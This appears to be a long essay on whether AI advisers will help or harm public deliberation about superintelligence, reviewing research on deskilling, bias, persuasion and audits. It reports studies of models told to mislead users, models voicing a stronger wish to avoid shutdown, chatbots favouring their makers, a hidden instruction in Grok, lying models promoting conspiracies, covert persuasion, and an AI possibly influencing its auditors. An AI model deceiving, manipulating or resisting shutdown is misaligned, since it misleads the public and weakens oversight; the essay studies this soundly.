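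The students also could not tell error from deceit. Those who had received feedback on an always-wrong model thought it about equally likely that the model was mistaken and that someone had told it to mislead them. A public that cannot tell an honest but incompetent adviser from a deceptive one may choose the wrong remedy, because the first needs better training and the second may have to be removed.

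These conversations lasted at most five minutes, and the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible. An ordinary assistant is rarely wrong every time, and someone who uses one for years will discover some of its mistakes, as when a recipe fails, but may never find out for certain whether its political advice was right.

People may also accept wrong answers from AI when no one is trying to persuade them. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes three experiments in which Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave studied cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI system's reasoning in place of one's own. Participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7%, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. The tasks were short, so the figures don't show whether years of use would make people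 more careful.

### What happens to skill

People may do worse after losing an AI tool because they have lost skill, because they no longer have the tool's help, or because they learned less with it than they would have by practising alone. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, therefore proposes testing people later, on new problems and without AI, and comparing them both with people who practised unaided and with people who did not practise. Few existing studies do all of this.

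The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, who had an average of 28 years' experience. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

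AI may not have caused the drop in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of examinations nearly doubled after AI arrived, so the doctors may have been rushed. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long they spent looking. The patients also differed, but one difference should have raised detection, because the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

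Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025 (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026). Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
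| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, a fall as large as the Polish estimate lies outside the trial's margin of error, but a smaller fall does not. AI had not helped those doctors, however, so they may never have come to depend on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, counted the Polish study as the only direct evidence on how doctors perform after exposure to AI. The Norwegian trial is a second such study, and its results conflict with those of the Polish study.

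The evidence that AI gets in the way of learning is stronger. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those with help understood it less well, averaging 50% on a quiz compared with 67% for those without, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. A single quiz cannot show whether the AI users would have caught up later.

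Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first, people solved fraction problems for about 13 minutes, some with an AI assistant that was removed without warning before the last three problems. The AI group solved 57% of these three problems and the control group 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and AI could have helped weaker participants meet that cutoff. In a second trial that fixed this, the gap was smaller, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%.

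In the second trial, people who mainly asked the assistant for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved fewer per minute than those who had not (3.42 versus 3.86).

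*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) is by far the longest of these learning studies, covering 26,811 secondary school students in one Chinese county over 30 months. It compares how students' results changed after they started using AI with the results of those who never did. After six months, homework scores were 18% higher and homework took about 30% less time, but scores in monthly exams without AI were 20% lower. Scores in the high-stakes entrance exams fell by 18% to 24%, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

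About four fifths of the AI users finished their homework so quickly that the AI had probably done it for them. Those who spent as long on it as non-users lost little. Students were not randomly assigned to use AI, though, and some may have started because they were already losing interest in school. The losses are also very large for education research, which is a reason to wait for similar results elsewhere before relying on the exact numbers.

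In this study, entrance exam scores fell slowly, which suggests that experiments lasting minutes underestimate the harm. But the loss after five months of AI use shrank from around 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in mid-2025, so students or teachers seem to be adapting. Thirty months of data are not enough to tell which effect would be larger over twenty years.

Judging claims is the skill closest to public deliberation. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people sort real news items from fake ones over four weeks. Discussing an item with a chatbot improved their accuracy by 21%. When they judged new items alone straight after the AI sessions, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start. But their accuracy before each session, when they also judged alone, did not change significantly. Trattner points out that no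 group went without AI for the whole month. Tiredness, boredom or harder items could explain part of the decline. The clearest result is that people did not learn to spot fakes from a month of correct explanations.

Some designs help people make better choices on their own. In an experiment Trattner cites, people chose more suitable exercises by themselves when the AI had explained how its choice differed from theirs than when it had given an ordinary explanation. Trattner also suggests testing systems that show the evidence and ask for the user's judgement before giving a verdict. Such systems take longer to use, so companies competing for users may not offer them by default.

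No study of chatbots can yet cover twenty years, but aviation has a longer history of automation. Trattner cites research showing that pilots in automated cockpits lose skills they rarely practise, especially mental ones such as navigation and recalling procedures. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. A parliament could similarly have its staff review some safety reports without AI, but it would have to start while it still had people able to teach them.

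### The case for relying on AI

Losing an unaided skill may be acceptable if results improve. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Even if the Polish study is right about the loss of skill, a hospital that always has AI could still get better results overall. Societies accepted similar trade-offs with calculators and satellite navigation.

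Human advisers have serious faults too. Špecián points out that experts are scarce and expensive, often struggle to explain themselves to outsiders, and know only their own field. They may also slant their advice to please funders or colleagues. A small country might have nobody who understands both AI safety and treaty law. An AI adviser could cover both, answer follow-up questions at any hour, and explain the same point as often as needed.

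Forecasting gives some of the best evidence that AI can help with uncertain public questions. The forecasting website Metaculus compares teams of professional forecasters with teams of AI systems. On questions from May to August 2026, ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). In spring 2025, the gap had been 20 points. AI systems also took the top two places in the 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines.

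A serious objection is that AI improves fastest where its answers are easy to check, as in programming, because developers can then reward a model for millions of correct attempts. Nobody can do that for a theory of justice or a fifteen-year strategy towards a rival state. Developers can ask people to rate such answers instead, but Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer flattering ones. Training on those ratings might therefore teach models to sound wise faster than it improves their judgment.

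In the Jones experiments, people learned to distrust a bad adviser only when someone told them the correct answers. When a question has no clear answer, users find it hard to recognise a bad adviser, and developers have similar trouble training a good one. Many decisions about superintelligence depend on such questions, including how much risk to accept and whether a rival would keep to a treaty for decades.

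Recent results count against the simplest version of the objection. AI caught up with professional forecasters within about a year, even though forecasting questions can take weeks or months to resolve and luck affects the scores. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on research tasks that are hard to score. The models that Hewitt and colleagues tested shifted opinions on policy much as deliberative polls had, although policy questions have no answer key. That is mildly reassuring, but it does not show that the models can work out a good policy that people have not thought of.

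A long delay would also produce some of the missing feedback. If AI systems made detailed forecasts in 2026 about international politics, AI accidents and treaty compliance in 2040, people in 2045 could score them and learn whether AI had been good at long-range strategy, though the systems would be long out of date. Someone has to collect and store the forecasts now, and the developers whose systems might score badly have little reason to do it.

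### When the adviser has a stake

Špecián argues that AI advisers have no careers to protect and no personal conflicts of interest. This is plausible for advice about fisheries or pensions, but much less plausible when a minister asks a company's chatbot whether that company should be allowed to build superintelligence. Biased advice could come from the model's training, its developer's commercial interests or pressure from a government, and each source of bias needs a different remedy.

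Training can give a model leanings that nobody chose. Ghosh and colleagues report that most larger models lean slightly left on average, although a single model may lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights. Ethan Perez and colleagues found in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) that training on human preferences made models express a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. These statements may not reflect anything like a wish, but a voter who asked such a model how easy it should be to switch off its successors might still get a slanted answer.

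Models may also favour writing by other models. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of products, scientific papers or films, with one description in each pair written by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the option with the AI-written description more often than human judges did. If a government used AI to compare a company's AI-written safety case with objections a critic wrote without AI, the critic might start at a disadvantage, even if no one intended it.

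A developer's commercial interests can shape its model more directly. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to test chatbots for manipulative design and found that some favoured their maker's products. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company removed the instruction and blamed an employee. A single hidden sentence like this could change the advice that millions of people receive, and users found this one only by getting the chatbot to reveal it.

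Subtler bias would be harder to find. A company might sincerely believe that its approach to safety is best and train its model on documents that explain why. The model could then recommend that approach without anyone meaning to deceive the public. A reader would see a reasonable argument and might not notice that the case for waiting another ten years was missing.

States can use law, licences or threats to influence what models write. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which Google's chatbot, then called Bard, declined to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. Bard also made more false statements about the Russian government in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. We cannot tell from the answers alone whether the cause was political pressure, caution by Google or poor Russian-language training data. China is more open about its demands. Its 2023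 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

A government that wanted to win a race to superintelligence could press AI companies to have their models play down the danger, and one that wanted a ban could press them to exaggerate it. Citizens in the two countries might then ask similar models the same question and get opposite answers. Anyone who compared the answers could see the disagreement, but comparing them would not reveal an error that both governments shared.

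These tests are relevant to whether AI advisers slant their advice about AI when their developers have a stake in it, but none settles the question. *DarkBench* covers promotion of a company's products, which is easier to recognise than slanted advice about regulation. The Hewitt experiment included proposals about AI chatbots, but a company has far less to lose from a rule on how chatbots talk to users than from a ban on its most ambitious project.

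Researchers could test this more directly, and at little expense, by describing the same safety problem to a model a thousand times, changing only the name of the company responsible, and checking whether the model gave more lenient assessments of its own maker. They could also ask in several languages whether governments should license, delay or ban superintelligence, and compare the answers with the range of views among independent experts. If they repeated the tests every year, people in 2045 would know whether the leanings had grown.

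### What independent advice, disclosure and audits could repair

A university or public agency would have no product to defend, so its AI adviser could correct a single company's bias. The adviser would do less to correct leanings that all models share, particularly if it was built on a commercial model. Ghosh and colleagues propose showing users several AI characters with different views instead of one voice. That could remind people that a question is open, but the characters usually run on the same model, so they may all miss the same fact.

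Špecián suggests making AI advisers debate each other in front of the assembly, and there is some evidence that this could help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they could not read, while two models argued for different answers. People were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. But the models could support their arguments with verified quotations from the story, whereas both sides in a debate over superintelligence would have to argue partly about things that have never happened.

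With disclosure, people would know who built an adviser, what instructions it has and who pays for it. They would have learned of the Grok instruction at once, but they still would not know how far to adjust for a bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who gained from high estimates. When the advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. The students in the Jones experiments had also read a warning that their adviser might be wrong.

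Outside auditors could compare thousands of answers to look for bias that individual users cannot see. With access to a model's instructions and training records, they might also find out whether a bias came from the developer, a government or the original training text. That access would have to be continuous, because an audit from 2044 is weak evidence about a model that changed last week. Auditors would also need to assess advice on questions whose answers nobody knows. They could show that a model favours its maker, but removing that bias would not make its advice correct.

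Auditors may come to depend on AI too. If the same model helps a company write its safety case and helps the auditor review it, both may overlook the same flaw. An agency could reduce the risk by using a different developer's model and by keeping some staff who regularly review cases without AI. Those staff would be slower than the AI and, on most cases, less accurate, so they would be an obvious target for budget cuts.

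Airport security offers a way to justify keeping them. Scanners insert images of fake weapons into pictures of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows supervisors how many fakes they miss. An agency could likewise plant known flaws in practice safety cases and record how often its staff, its AI advisers and the two together find them. Staff would get the practice that preserves skill and the feedback that the Jones participants needed to recognise a bad adviser. But the exercise can only include kinds of flaw that its designers have thought of, and a superintelligent system might fail in a way nobody has anticipated.

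## Persuasion: what AI can do in a conversation and over years

An AI adviser can mislead people even when nobody intends it to. The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument is about companies, governments or AI systems that try to mislead people and steer opinion through the channels people use for news and advice.

Trying to change someone's mind is not wrong in itself, and people do it to each other through much of deliberation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to avoid that scrutiny. A company's chatbot is persuading a voter if it says that a new system passed 400 safety tests and the voter can look them up, even though the company profits. It is manipulating the voter if it made up the tests. Leaving out ten tests that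 the system failed falls in between, because every statement is true but the voter can't weigh the reasons that matter most.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or a leading AI model instructed to persuade mainly by supplying information, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

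The human opponents were chosen for their skill at persuasion. One group came from the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A third group was made up of 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

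AI moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The table gives the results for the human groups, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
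| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The most persuasive individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, well short of AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

Forty-three of the debaters received eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance (−0.5 to 2.5).

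The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the coached debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over them fell to 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in an AI conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. These 13 averages don't prove that the claims caused the differences, and people also enjoyed the slower AI less, which may have made it less persuasive. But accuracy seems to have mattered little. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and people who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

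This makes Simon's distinction hard to apply. Spending two minutes checking each of the 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation would take over an hour, so almost nobody will check the reasons, even though they are open to inspection.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control conversation did (1.5 to 11.6), and the AI raised 21.3 pence more (16.6 to 26.0). People might be more careful when voting than when deciding whether to give away up to £1. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, also reports sizeable effects on actions such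 as signing petitions. But effects on opinions did not predict effects on actions, and conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act.

Most of the effects then faded. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same positions, typically about ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which may be no effect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave from a new £1 bonus.

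### Eight weeks of covert argument

Few people would spend 14 minutes arguing about housing policy with a stranger outside a paid study. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla et al., 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

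Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

The covert chatbot may have had no effect. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for a simple comparison of two of them would be roughly 0.09 standard deviations either way, though adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow it. On that rough calculation, the covert chatbot's effect could also have been as much as a third of the open conversation's. The open conversation's effect is far larger than the margin of error.

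The most likely reason for the gap is exposure. A persuader has to reach people before it can convince them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, call these steps "receive" and "accept", following the political scientist John Zaller. Researchers guarantee the first step when they assign people to a conversation. The covert chatbot could try to persuade users only after they mentioned the policy, and people mostly use chatbots for other things. If one user in eleven had raised the subject and then shifted as much as people did in the open conversation, the average shift would have been about 0.033 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla and colleagues found. But the result would also fit if more users had each encountered less persuasion, or if users had changed their minds in the second week and drifted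 back by the eighth.

Attention is scarce outside this experiment too. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI. Even if those 73 had moved by 21 points on average, opinion among all 8,000 would have shifted by only 0.2 points. Campaigns may also put people off by trying to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaigner or a chatbot contacting them about a political issue, and reports that they reacted less favorably to attempts at persuasion and to the use of AI.

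AI therefore lowers the cost of persuasion by less than it lowers the cost of producing arguments. Simon reports that Chen and colleagues estimated that a campaign using AI would spend $48 to $75 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. The saving is useful, but it is far smaller than the difference in cost between a chatbot's message and an hour of a canvasser's time.

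An AI's effect on people's views also depends on whether it has been told to take a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instructed to argue for one side changed people's positions. Models that only gave information had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. But Hewitt and colleagues found shifts when people discussed policy proposals with leading models, so the effect may depend on whether people ask for facts or discuss what should be done.

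### What small shifts could add up to

A shift of one point every eight weeks would matter a great deal if the points accumulated. Suppose each eight-week period of covert persuasion adds 1 point, and a share r of the shift built up so far survives to the next period. After n periods, the total shift is

1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

which approaches 1/(1 − r) as the periods go by. Twenty years contain about 130 periods.

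| Share that survives each period (r) | Shift after two years | Shift after twenty years | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| 0.7 | 3.3 points | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.9 | 7.5 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 0.99 | 12 points | 73 points | 100 points |

The cumulative effect of persuasion depends almost entirely on r, the share of a shift that remains after eight weeks. If r is 0.5, twenty years of persuasion move people no further than the first few months do. If r is 0.99, a shift takes more than ten years to fade by half, and the total keeps growing throughout the twenty years.

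In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 14% of AI's effect remained after ten months, or between five and six periods. If the effect fades at a constant rate, r is roughly 0.70 and the long-run shift is a little over 3 points. The confidence interval for the remaining effect puts r between about 0.53 and 0.78, and the long-run shift between 2 and 4.5 points. An earlier study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, suggests faster fading. It found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month, which would make r only 0.15 to 0.20.

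The two studies used different models and questions, but together they suggest that people lose most of a shift within weeks and the rest much more slowly. If about 40% is left after one month and 14% after ten, the remainder shrinks by about a fifth every eight weeks. The part that fades slowly matters most over decades. In the worst case, the last 14% never fades, so each eight-week period permanently adds about 0.14 points, for a total of about 18 points over twenty years. Ten months is the longest follow-up so far for conversations with AI, so nobody can rule this out.

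Beliefs about facts may also last longer than opinions about policy. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the effect showed no sign of fading after two months. That would put r close to 1, at least for the first period. If other factual beliefs are as durable, a covert persuader in the 2030s might achieve more by convincing people that no AI company has ever had a serious accident than by arguing for a particular law.

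The formula also assumes that there is only one persuader. If a rival adds 0.8 points in the other direction in each period, the net push is only 0.2 points, and at r = 0.9 the public ends up 2 points from where it started instead of 10. But rivals will not always cancel each other out. If every large AI company wants permission to build superintelligence, their chatbots could all push the same way.

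Opinion also cannot keep moving at the same speed, because fewer people are left to persuade as more are won over. If only half the public is open to persuasion, and each period moves 2% of the people in that half who have not yet moved, the first period still adds 1 point. But at r = 0.99 the shift after twenty years is about 33 points, less than half the 73 in the table.

Topics also change. In 2045 the public will be considering treaties and companies that did not exist when a 2030 campaign made its case. General attitudes, such as trust in AI developers, are more likely to carry over than opinions about a particular bill.

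Even a small shift can decide a close vote. If 3% of voters move from no to yes, the gap between the two sides changes by six points. Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016 by less than four points.

Researchers could measure r much more directly by extending the eight-week experiment to two years, stopping the covert arguments for some users halfway through, and tracking how quickly those users' opinions returned to the control group's. An ethics board might refuse to allow the longer deception, although the researchers could choose a harmless topic.

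### Whether truth has an advantage

Persuasive AI could improve public debate if true claims were much easier to argue for than false ones. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories. In two experiments with 2,193 Americans, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI remained effective when people knew it would try to change their minds, when its answers were half as long, and when it sent one tailored message instead of holding a conversation. Its effect shrank substantially only when they told it to persuade without facts or arguments.

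That is good news for deliberation, because it suggests that people with implausible beliefs still respond to evidence. It also suggests that other people could persuade them just as effectively if they had the same evidence at hand.

But people respond to false evidence too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. When the model had argued for the conspiracy, people rated it as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards than when it had argued against it.

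Truth had some advantages in these experiments. Large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against a conspiracy than when it argued for one. Arguing against a conspiracy also greatly improved the practice social media posts people wrote afterwards, while arguing for one had little effect on the posts. A later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

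Whoever runs the model can remove such safeguards, and may have a reason to. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people, covering 707 political positions. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Training a model for persuasion mattered more than its size, so a campaign would not need the largest model. Tailoring arguments to each person's views and background added little.

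A developer can avoid part of this trade-off. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. But a model that made only accurate claims could still be one-sided. The evidence on superintelligence will probably be incomplete enough for both sides to make a long case from true statements.

Another problem with persuasion that works equally well for true and false claims is that being convinced is no longer evidence that a claim is true. Suppose a persuader convinces listeners 60% of the time when a claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false. A listener who began undecided, at 50%, and came away convinced has good reason to be 75% sure the claim is true, because 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If the persuader succeeds 60% of the time either way, that listener should stay at 50%, however good the argument seemed.

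In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people who know a skilled arguer could convince them of almost anything may be right to ignore arguments, even good ones. A public that reasoned this way would be hard to manipulate, but it would also be hard to warn if researchers found a real flaw in a plan for superintelligence, because even a clear explanation might not persuade anyone.

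### Warnings and labels

People seem to argue back less when they know they are talking to AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. All participants talked to a language model, but some believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was AI objected less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in arguing with something they thought had no real opinion or could not change its opinion. This problem is separate from flattery and misplaced trust, since someone can distrust a chatbot and still not bother to argue with it.

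A short warning can make AI less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some people that developers and others can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (37% to 60%). Telling people which side the AI would take gave no significant extra protection. The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

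Participants read the warning just before a single conversation. People who saw it every day for twenty years might come to ignore it, as many now ignore cookie notices on websites. Schools could teach the same lesson in more depth, but Orchinik and Rand's results do not show how long the effect would last.

Labels that only identify the author appear to have less effect. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which policy messages moved opinions by almost 10 points. Labels attributing the messages to AI or to a human expert made no difference, although most people believed the labels. The messages were fixed texts, so readers could not argue back, and the reluctance to argue that Tomaino describes could not have affected the results.

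Warnings can protect false beliefs as well as true ones. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less able to correct the misconception when people had been warned that the chatbot was biased against their party. Yet in *Just the Facts*, people who knew that the AI was trying to change their minds still gave up conspiracy beliefs. Perhaps people who know they are being persuaded can still accept strong evidence, but stop listening once they think the persuader is on the other side.

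If so, partisanship could do more damage than persuasion. In 2026, people who talk to a chatbot about AI policy may not associate the chatbot with any party. By the 2040s, politicians may have spent years attacking one company's model as left-wing and another's as right-wing. A company criticized in an accurate AI-written report could then dismiss it by calling the model partisan, without answering the criticism.

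### Why the future may differ

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI persuasion has not worked outside experiments. Political campaigns and intelligence agencies worldwide can now use models that beat champion debaters. If that skill carried over to real politics, its effects should be visible, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. Simon likewise thinks that getting people's attention is harder than arguing well.

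The absence of visible effects is some evidence that they are small, but a shift of one or two points would be hard to detect in an election with hundreds of other influences. Campaigns have also only just started using AI to communicate with voters. In October 2026, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that American campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them.

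Experiments suggest that campaigns have a reason to keep using AI to persuade voters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models with standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people, and found that the models were more persuasive. Anthropic's Claude models were the most effective and xAI's Grok the least. But a chatbot needs someone to reply, unlike a television advertisement, which can reach people who are watching something else.

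AI has quickly become more persuasive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in 2023 that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, according to Tadepalli. A review that Tadepalli cites pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found AI about as persuasive as people on average. In text conversations, leading models now persuade people better than experts do. But more skill alone may not change much if hardly anyone has such conversations.

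The better reason to expect a different future is that people's exposure to AI will probably increase. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment could argue only when a user mentioned one economic policy. An assistant in 2045 might summarise the news each morning, answer questions about it and draft letters to members of parliament. In the months before a decision about superintelligence, the subject would come up often in these tasks, even when users hadn't chosen to discuss politics.

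Using an assistant for years could also change how people respond to its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. Someone who has confided in the same assistant for fifteen years may respond to it more as they would to a friend. Its developer would also have years of conversations to learn from, and could find out which arguments people still accept a year later.

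None of this guarantees a large effect. People may grow more resistant to AI persuasion as they get used to it, as many have with advertising, and rival assistants may present opposing arguments. The eight-week result also came from a chatbot that people were already using for ordinary purposes, so regular use alone is not enough to move opinion far. The optimists have the better evidence about present systems, but they have none from a time when AI delivers most information and a single subject dominates the news.

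Limited exposure protects small groups of decision-makers less than it protects most voters. Most voters will go weeks without mentioning superintelligence to a chatbot, but officials drafting a licensing law would discuss it with one every day. If three members of a fifteen-person committee are undecided, persuading them could matter more than moving national opinion by a percentage point. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI system with its own goals could influence the people who audit it.

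Equal access to persuasive AI would help, but would not remove the power of the companies that supply it. Cheap persuasive AI could let a small charity argue as skilfully as a large corporation, and accurate models might leave citizens better informed than today's campaigns do. But as Hackenburg and colleagues note, a developer can decide which positions its models will argue for. A company could let its models make the strongest case for licensing superintelligence but only cautiously summarise the case for a ban. Campaigners for a ban would then have a weaker advocate than their opponents, even though both sides had paid for the same product.

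## AI-assisted deliberation: mediators and representatives

The skills that make AI persuasive, such as finding arguments quickly and stating them clearly, could also help people reason together. Researchers and some governments already use AI to help groups exchange reasons and find where they agree. If this works on hard questions, societies could have better ways of making decisions by the 2040s than they do now, which might offset some of the damage that pessimists expect.

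### Citizens' assemblies and their limits

A citizens' assembly is a group of people picked by lottery to match the population in traits such as age, sex and region. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question in small groups over several weekends, and vote on recommendations. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the following year. France's climate convention of 150 citizens had less effect. President Macron had promised to pass on its proposals unfiltered, but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them.

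In a deliberative poll, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of people before and after they read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups and question experts. The change in their answers suggests what the public might think if it had time to consider the question. Participants make no joint recommendations.

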